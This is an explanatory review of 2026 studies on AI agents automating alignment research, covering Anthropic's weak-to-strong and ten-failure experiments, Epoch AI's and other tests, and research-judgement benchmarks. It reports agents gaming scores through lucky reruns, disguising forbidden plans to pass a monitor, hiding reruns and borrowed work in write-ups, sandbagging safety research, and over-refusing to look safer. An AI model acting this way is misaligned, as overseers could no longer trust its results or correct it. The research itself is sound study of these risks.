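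Two methods are also a very small sample, and tests on new material do not catch every false success. On maths and code, the researchers found that methods which exploited patterns in the data also did well on different material, apparently because it contained the same patterns. They recommend searching for methods on several datasets at once, then testing those methods on entirely new datasets.

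The trial on a production model went worse. Anthropic applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best version gained 0.5 points, within the range of random variation. Press coverage emphasised this failure. The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude "beat human researchers on an alignment task" but that the results "vanished in production".

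The Decoder and Anthropic's own summary both describe the method in this trial as the best one, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical account as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78. Anthropic tested only this idea at production scale, so there is no evidence yet on whether the 0.97 method would have done better. The trial failed at the first of the five steps above. When the researchers asked the underlying model to choose A or B, its answers did not favor either option strongly enough to correct the teacher's labels. The researchers suspect that they asked the question badly, since they never tried letting the model reason before it chose.

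That is a reasonable excuse for one disappointing trial, but agents still tend to find methods that depend on particular features of the models and data they work with, as Wen and colleagues themselves point out. A high PGR on two small models is a reason to try a method on a large model, but not to expect it to work.

### Whether the human comparison was fair

A post on the forum LessWrong, *takes on automating alignment*, argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also describe the human comparison as "bounded". Two people spent one week tuning methods published by others. The agents could start from that work and were asked to invent something better.

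One of the agents' simpler methods supports the objection. It trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68, almost three times the best human result. The researchers had already tuned a method that uses only confident labels, so with another week someone might well have thought to add the second stage.

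But the problem had been hard for people outside Anthropic too. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested several ways to improve on the basic approach of 2023, and only one, a version of the reward for confidence, showed possible signs of consistent improvement. EleutherAI used different models and data, so the results are not directly comparable, but the low human score was probably not just due to the two researchers performing poorly.

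Because of this objection, the comparison does little to settle whether agents have better ideas than people. The objection matters less if the question is whether a developer can get useful results by paying for agents, since the number of experiments is part of what the developer is buying, and $18,000 is cheap. But each extra trial also gives an agent another chance to get lucky or to find a flaw in the scorer, so the number of experiments, which is the agents' main advantage, is also a reason to distrust their score.

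An independent replication would help show how much of the improvement is real, but none appears to have been published.

### What "already practical" covers

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research on "outcome-gradable problems", those that a fixed measure can score, "is already practical". The evidence supports this claim for problems like theirs, where experiments are cheap and people watch for cheating. Nine agents produced several understandable methods, at least one of which worked well on data that the agents had not used to discover it.

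Outside researchers classify the experiment in different ways. Bowkis and colleagues give it as an example of "relatively open-ended" research that agents can do at an early stage of automation, whereas Kirgis and colleagues class it with narrow tasks that a computer can score. Both descriptions fit, because the agents could try almost anything but had no say in what counted as success. People still had to check whether the agents were solving the problem or only raising the score, and whether the methods worked elsewhere. The agents' own scores were misleading on both points.

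The claim does not cover using the methods in production. Wen and colleagues write that significant challenges remain at production scale, even for problems where results can be scored, because a developer also cares whether a method runs efficiently on its hardware and fits its existing systems.

Despite the headline numbers, the researchers defend the approach mainly on the modest ground that agents could take over well-defined problems, leaving people more time for vaguer and riskier ones that need human judgement. That work would include designing the measures, which Wen and colleagues now consider the main bottleneck. The LessWrong post, despite its doubts about the comparison, also urges researchers to turn more alignment tasks into a form that agents can score, and suggests keeping the final test data out of the agents' reach and planting traps to catch cheating. Anthropic's follow-up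 in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten other problems.

Anthropic also hopes for a much larger benefit. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in every field, developers could use it to train agents on tasks that people judge badly, such as planning a research project. People would be the weak teachers, and the agents would learn to judge better than they do. Agents' research would then no longer be limited to problems that can be scored, which is why the team chose this problem over others with a convenient score.

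But nobody can calculate a PGR for such tasks. The calculation requires correct answers, both to train the fully supervised student and to mark the test. The agents also consulted a scorer that had those answers throughout their search. For a task that people cannot judge, a developer would have to find a method on other problems and trust it to carry over. In tests of this so far, one method worked on maths and code, another failed on code, and one trial on a production model showed no clear gain.

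Even a method that carried over perfectly between existing datasets might fail with a superhuman system, for two reasons that Burns and colleagues gave in 2023. First, a small model's mistakes may be unlike a person's. A superhuman system will probably understand very well how people judge things, so it could easily learn to imitate its supervisors' errors, whereas a present-day student model has had little reason to learn how a particular small model goes wrong. Second, present-day students were trained on a great deal of text by people who are good at the tasks being tested, which may make the students' knowledge unusually easy to draw out. A system that has surpassed human experts will have no such text to learn from.

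## The experiment on ten alignment failures of August 2026

Anthropic's second experiment moved from one research problem to ten known faults, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents search for training methods that would reduce each fault in a small open model. The agents found a method for every fault, and the methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen. The agents' methods beat experienced researchers' ideas on all seven faults the researchers chose, though the researchers had only one attempt at each idea. In a separate test, an agent brought an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's score on an automated safety audit. The small models became worse at following instructions. The authors later gave the paper a narrower title.

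### The score

For each fault, Chen and colleagues chose a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that clearly had it, and three to five sets of test questions, mostly from public benchmarks. The sets test for the fault in different ways. The jailbreak tests, for example, use three disguises for harmful requests, so a model that learns to spot only one still fails the others.

Each test gives the share of the gap to a perfect mark that a training method closes:

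gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The measure resembles the PGR of the April experiment, except that the top of the PGR scale is the score reached by training on correct answers.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on one test, 80 per cent on another and nothing on the third. The ordinary average is 57 per cent, but the geometric mean is zero because one of the shares is zero. If the method closed 10 per cent of the gap on the third test, the geometric mean would be 42 per cent. An agent therefore can't succeed by working only on the easy tests.

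This rule explains some of the low totals. The best method for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, closed 68 per cent of the gap on one test and 33 per cent on another. Its total was only 26 per cent, which implies it closed about 8 per cent on the third.

### How the agents worked

Before each search, four Claude agents read the research literature and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for each method they found. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the latest scores, picked an idea and wrote a short paper about it. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code and had to approve it before the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the result and posted the scores for all five agents to see.

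The monitor rejected any method that took training data from the benchmarks, from a larger model or from the agent itself. Without the last two rules, an agent could have succeeded by training the small model to imitate a better-behaved one, which would have shown little about the agent's ability to do research. Chen and colleagues also closed the loophole that had let agents work out hidden answers in April, by giving the August agents only a few summary scores after they submitted a trained model.

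Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may say Sydney if the user offers a tip for an answer they like, or if it has to continue a text that already contains the mistake. The winning method against deception, which an agent produced, records the model's answers to neutral questions and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. Training only on false claims might teach the model to contradict everything, so the method pairs each false claim with an identically worded true one. The model can then do well only by judging whether each claim is true. Other examples teach it to keep following harmless formatting requests. The full set has 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and the model wrote the answers itself.

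### What the agents achieved

The table shows the share of the gap that the agents' best method closed for each fault, and the share that the best human idea closed. The human figures do not account for a check on general abilities, which some of the human ideas failed.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 0% (5 ideas) |
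| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% (6 ideas) |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 15% (3 ideas) |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% (7 ideas) |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% (4 ideas) |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | No ideas |
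| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 23% (1 idea) |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% (4 ideas) |

These percentages come from the tests on which the agents were trying to improve results, and each is the best of roughly 150 attempts in a typical search, so luck has inflated them somewhat. Results on other tests are better evidence.

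For each fault, Chen and colleagues held back one test that posed the same problem in a new setting. The agents working on prompt injection, for instance, never saw the test in which the model uses software tools. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues plot these gains but don't give figures for them.

One side experiment suggests that passing a single held-out test is weaker evidence than it seems. In it, a team worked on prompt injection with only one test to improve. The team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test but only 2 per cent on a second test, and it made the model worse on a third. Yet it closed 69 per cent of the gap on the held-out test with software tools, so it would have passed the check used in the main experiment even though it had plainly failed to cure prompt injection in general.

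Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, giving each team a single, different test. Every team improved on its own test, but the average change on the unseen tests was close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should work on as many tests as possible at once.

### Conversations with an auditor

The most independent test in the main experiment used Petri, an automated auditing tool. Each conversation with the model lasted one, three or five turns, and an AI judge rated the worst behaviour in it from 1 (safest) to 10. Chen and colleagues did not use these ratings to choose the methods. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length.

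They give exact ratings for two faults, from 100 three-turn conversations per method:

| Model | Prompt injection | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Trained with a middling method | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Trained with the winning method | 2.1 | 5.7 |

The winning methods for these two faults closed almost the same share of the gap on the agents' own tests, 79 and 82 per cent. In the audit, the prompt injection method took the model 86 per cent of the way to the safest rating, while the deception method took it only 28 per cent. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have thought both problems were mostly solved, even though the model given the deception method still did badly in open conversation.

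The middling methods did about as well as the winners. This may mean that the agents' later work improved their scores without making the models much safer, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per fault and don't claim to know. The worst deception method they audited made the model slightly less honest than it was before training, although its benchmark total was above zero.

"Deception" also has a narrower meaning here than in most discussions of AI risk. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems that may need different fixes, and they chose tests that cover only lying under pressure. They did not study a model that deceives people in pursuit of its own hidden aims.

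The methods also worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, with up to 14 billion parameters, including some from a different developer. In two further runs, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The average audit rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 in the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 in the larger one. The agents were trying to lower this rating directly, so the results show that they could improve a larger model's score, but not that the improvement would carry over to another test.

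### The human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people through the data company Surge AI and paid them $150 an hour. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in detail. Another expert reviewed each description, and the study team then coded the method and trained the model with it three times.

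The 30 ideas covered seven faults, and for each of these the agents eventually did better than the best human idea. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so, or about 32 hours of agent time. At the study's figure of $4 per agent-hour, that costs about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea. Neither amount includes the cost of the chips used for training.

The comparison is lopsided, and Chen and colleagues say they don't regard it as direct. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The geometric mean makes a single attempt especially risky, because a human idea that helped on two tests and slightly hurt on a third scored zero. An agent could see which test had lowered its score and try again half an hour later. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social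 bias scored zero, but some might have done well after one adjustment.

Anthropic repeats the warning about iteration in its public summary, but the summary's most striking comparison is that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and people closed 20 per cent. The agents' figure is the average of their best results over several runs, whereas the human figure is the average of all six ideas people tried. The best human idea closed 68 per cent of the gap, using the same basic approach as the agents' winning method, which was to train the model to stand by its own honest answers.

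Another part of the study is a better test of whose ideas were stronger. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from a human idea that the agents could improve or eventually abandon. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. So the agents' advantage seems to have come mostly from being able to test and revise ideas, and much less from starting with better ones.

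Chen and colleagues instead conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem. That would be a change from April, when different starting directions helped a lot. But they also point out that all the August agents began with a survey of methods that people had published. The agents mostly stayed close to that survey, so people had already supplied much of the guidance. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were versions of one known technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Five agents working on jailbreaks each started from a different human idea, but they had converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts.

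The agents could be more original when Chen and colleagues required it. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it found too predictable. The resulting method for power seeking matched the earlier benchmark score and did far better in the audit. The one for sycophancy scored higher on the benchmark but did worse in the audit.

### What the fixes cost

Training that makes a model safer can also make it less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program can check. They disqualified a method only if the margin of error around the trained model's score lay entirely below the margin around the original model's score. These margins are wide because the tests have so few questions, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass.

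Instruction-following became worse in all ten cases. In five of them, including deception and jailbreaks, it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the model's maths score by 10 points. Any one of the drops in instruction-following could be chance, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall in only about one in a thousand such experiments. The tests used the same prompts each time, so the results are not fully independent and the true odds are less extreme, but the loss is probably real.

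Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse in abilities but cannot show that abilities are unchanged. Anthropic is less careful in its summary, where it writes that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Following instructions is a large part of what customers pay for, so a developer would probably not accept a 10-point loss in it to fix one fault.

A model can also look safer simply by refusing more requests. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, checks rejected 73 of the agents' 340 attempts, 69 of them at least partly because the model had started refusing harmless requests. On a variant of the main measure, the best attempt that passed scored 22 per cent overall, while the best rejected one scored 48 per cent. The agents could raise the score much further, but only by making the model less helpful. The checks worked here because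 Chen and colleagues had expected this shortcut and measured it in advance.

### Cheating

After each run, a Claude model read the full record of every agent's work, including its written reasoning. Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). None of the methods reported in the study came from those 39 attempts.

In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This was the only kind of cheating that got a method into the top three for its fault, and it did so once. In ten cases, agents wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. In eight, they tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. These eight are the most worrying, because the agents knew the rule and planned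 how to get around the system enforcing it. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

The true rate may be higher than 2.4 per cent because the monitor depended partly on agents writing down what they intended. Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intentions, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

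People may also struggle to check such work. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three similar projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes in dense jargon. Researchers who read through them often formed wrong impressions. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when they would. Chen and colleagues made their own runs easier to follow by requiring the agent to write a short paper on each method before it saw any results, so that it could not invent a convenient explanation afterwards. A monitor checked that the code did what the paper described.

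### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Opus 4.8

In the main experiment, a strong model fixed much weaker ones. Bootstrapping requires a weaker model to fix a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The early version had received some initial training with alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

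Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults at once. It could write training data but not change the training method, and Petri audits scored each attempt. Checks rejected any attempt that made one fault significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best had only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72 per cent.

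Both figures measure progress from the early version, which therefore scores zero. On this audit, Sonnet 5 achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement that Anthropic's full training did. Chen and colleagues do not give the early version's raw audit rating, which would show how much there was to fix. On Petri's scale, closing 65 per cent of the gap would take a badly behaved model from 6 to about 2.8, but it would take a model that started at 2 only to about 1.4, a much smaller improvement.

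This result is still much better than that of April's failed trial on a production model, which used a method that agents had found on small models. In August the agent worked directly on the large model and could respond to what it saw, which is closer to how a developer would use one.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result shows an agent can replace Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 had more than 50 chances to improve its rating on this audit, and Chen and colleagues report no held-out test for the run. They also did not check whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning (training by reward) that a model may go through afterwards. Finally, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it trained, scoring 156 to its 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. The test therefore provides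 little evidence about whether an agent could align a much more capable model.

Anthropic describes the winning data as about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. Chen and colleagues compare the data with published training recipes for open models, which used 125 to 600 times as many examples. In both comparisons, the larger procedures were meant to accomplish more. Anthropic says the ten faults are narrow compared with those it deals with in production.

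### The change of title

The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure. The main results are the same in both versions.

Chen and colleagues also softened some of the text. The original abstract said that the methods worked "while preserving general capability", and the new one says "largely preserving". The new abstract also describes the human methods as "one-shot". The original paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and AI systems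 graded many of the answers. Some of the stronger language remains, including a claim that the agents "reliably" improved their scores on every fault.

The new title fits the evidence better, though the later version gives no reason for the change. The agents made progress because somebody had already identified each fault and written several tests for it. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous faults may be too new or too rare to have a test, and then an agent has no score to improve. They also accept that their results may not extend to what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks.

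## How AI agents do on open-ended research

In both of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, people chose the problem and the tests before the agents started work. Researchers outside the company have given agents broader tasks, with much worse results. In one study, agents failed to invent a training method close to as good as a recent human one. In another, they did all the engineering for two research papers, which experts rejected. The agents' poor judgement seems to explain much of this, although in one recent test a model chose experiments better than human experts did.

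### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could match a recent advance by human researchers. Each agent had to invent a new way to improve a model after its initial training, and the new method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method developed by humans that the agents had never seen.

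A model that learns programming by trial and error normally receives only a score for each attempt, but a program that crashes also produces an error message explaining what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a method that helps a model learn more from failed attempts by turning such messages into a detailed training signal, without using a separate model as a teacher.

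GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. However, the method slowed training a lot, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI accounted for this and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

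Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, as some of Anthropic's agents had done in April. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Both agents described their new methods at length, though the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods built on.

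Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the method in its write-up, although it had searched the provided code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but stopped after several poor results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

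The test is hard because Epoch AI compared the agents with a human project that had succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied here, Fable 5's result understates what the underlying model can do.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

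Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open-ended task. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and told an agent to write its own paper on it. The human authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, full web access, computing power and a separate $3,000 to spend on model use.

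For the first question, which was alignment research, the agent had to find out whether people can split a model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. Such traits can affect how readily a model cheats or takes unapproved actions. For the second question, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the right answers.

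The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They had no complaint about the agents' engineering. The agents had fixed faults in their computing environments, run hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with almost no human help. This surprised the study's team, since nine of the 11 members who answered a question beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

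### Why the authors rejected the papers

The agents abandoned promising ideas too quickly. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small experiments that relied on artificial changes to the data. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm using the model's internal workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example", though Nguyen's own experience confirmed that the signals the agent had tried do not work.

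Some of the experiments could not have answered the question. The personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing deeper about it has changed. The agent also picked its five main traits by hand, and its results no longer held when it expanded the list to ten.

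The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and in about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised, but it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave both about the same weight. They usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting.

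If AI can recognise bad research better than it can do good research, developers could use AI reviewers to train better agents. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes to the set-up could produce very different verdicts from the same kind of AI judge.

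More time or money would probably not have fixed the papers, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, but like the others, it ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not inflate their results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. Epoch AI's agents may have inflated their results because they had a score to raise, though the models and instructions also differed.

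Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may also be biased because some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But a circular measurement is a flaw regardless of the reviewers' views, and the team has published the reviews so that others can check them.

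### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence on agents' research judgement. It tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carried it out. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks using the same coding agent, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task. Every attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

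Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model saved:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's speed multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' speed multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months.

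At least one task resembles alignment work, because it involves making models resist prompts designed to make them misbehave. This result is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that agents lack research taste. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with a fixed problem, a clear score and quick feedback. The agents in the Kirgis study had to decide what counted as a good answer, and they went wrong there. They also ran on an older model, so model progress may explain some of the difference.

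Models do worse when they have to choose an approach without quick feedback. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models based on papers available in 2025, with what human researchers published in 2026. The models chose many of the same problems and general methods as people, but rarely the same concrete plans. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models were not finding good ideas that people had missed. However, the reviewers were predicting success, and experts can be wrong about unusual ideas.

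Agents also have trouble picking the best of their own proposals. In *rTaste* (2026), each agent proposed five cheap experiments that could test a research idea. About three in five of the larger models' proposals met the study's standard, but there was no evidence that the proposal an agent picked was better than the first one it wrote.

Even agents' high-scoring solutions rarely contain new ideas. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined the best solutions that agents had found to a range of AI research tasks. Only three of the 252 were novel, 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring, and the rest mostly combined known techniques. Combining known techniques may be enough for much alignment work, where developers often need a fix that works more than a new one, but it would not produce the breakthroughs that critics such as Lermen think are necessary.

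### Tests of conceptual alignment work

Two studies published in August 2026 come closer to the conceptual side of alignment research. Anthropic was involved in both, and its models don't look especially good in either.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The standard was the opinion of experienced researchers, whose agreement with each other was only 53 per cent at first. It rose to 68 per cent after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly held judgements. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the standard on 77 per cent of these pairs.

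Fable 5 agreed with it 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

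Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, tested reasoning about questions that experiments cannot settle. Their index combines three tests:

- Judging arguments, which counts for 60 per cent. Models rate 1,461 objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Epoch AI explains that the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.
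- Consistency, which counts for 20 per cent. A model should not, for example, give a higher probability to two things both being true than to one of them alone.
- Decision theory, which counts for 20 per cent. Models answer multiple-choice questions about situations such as dealing with a copy of oneself.

Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6 out of a realistic maximum of about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching the limit of the argument test in about a year. On the decision theory questions, which have definite answers, Fable 5 already gets 98 per cent right.

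These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes AI will help with conceptual alignment research. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so the main test partly measures agreement with Cooper. The models also only had to judge objections that somebody had already written, whereas a researcher has to notice missing objections and decide whether they matter enough to change the plan. Opus 5 led this index but scored near chance on safety proposals. This suggests that a model can be good at judging arguments without being good at choosing research, though the proposal test is too small to be sure.

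AISafetyResearchBench, a large safety research benchmark that frmsaul wants, does not exist yet. It would cover only work with a checkable numerical result. Researchers could use it to detect models that deliberately do badly at safety research, which frmsaul reports OpenAI has caught GPT-6 Astra doing. Such behaviour would make a low score hard to interpret, because the model might have been either unable or unwilling to do the work.

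### How far the results carry over to alignment

An alignment team may be happy with a correct but dull finding, even though conference reviewers look for new and interesting ones. The rejected personality paper contained a small result of this kind, that training a model on the *style* of a misaligned model did not make it misbehave more widely. Africa found this significant because it was unexpected. A human team could pick out that result and ignore the rest of the paper.

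Other mistakes would be more serious in alignment research than in a conference paper. The agent that tried a few signals concluded that no such signal could work. A safety team would make the same error if it looked for bad behaviour in a few ways, found none and declared the model safe.

Developers may not need agents that can run whole projects alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing roughly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. So agents can speed up research a great deal while people still supply much of the judgement. The same could be true of alignment research, but only while there are enough people with good judgement to direct the agents.

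Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own workplace, including planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's work. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including those two, met the standard expected of an employee.

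### The comparison with mathematics

In 2026 AI systems proved several mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, which strongly suggests that such systems can have original ideas. Fable 5, which made no progress on Epoch AI's training task, scored 88 per cent on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

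The difference is partly in how people can check the work. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer check every step, so a proof that passes is just as sound if an agent failed a thousand times before finding it. In a noisy experiment, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce a few results that look impressive only by chance. Epoch AI's agents failed even with a score to guide them, so having a score is not enough. The score also has to be hard to raise by chance and easy enough to measure often.

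Mathematics also gives an agent a question that is already well defined. The checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people decide whether the statement is worth proving and whether it captures what they wanted to know. In alignment research, much of the difficulty is in reaching such a question. A researcher could correctly prove that a training method produces an honest model under certain assumptions, even if those assumptions are false of every real model. Some of the Kirgis study's coauthors blame the agents' failures on a lack of creativity, others on an inability to let go of their first conclusions. The mathematical results favour the second explanation, because agents that can find a new proof when a computer checks their work are evidently creative enough to try something else when an experiment fails.

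## Whether people could trust the results

Even if agents become good at research, a developer has to decide whether their findings show that its next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the findings could be convincing but wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. This would be worse than finding no way to align the next model, because a developer that finds nothing knows it has failed and can stop. A scheming model could add to the danger by sabotaging the research.

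The argument rests on four claims:

- Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is aligned, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.
- People are systematically bad at judging what this evidence means and at combining it into an overall safety assessment.
- AI agents' mistakes will be harder for people to spot than human researchers' mistakes.
- A mistake in the assessment may come to light only after the developer has deployed the model.

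If all four are true, a developer can't rely on correcting mistakes as it goes. It would need agents that make these difficult judgements reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train such agents.

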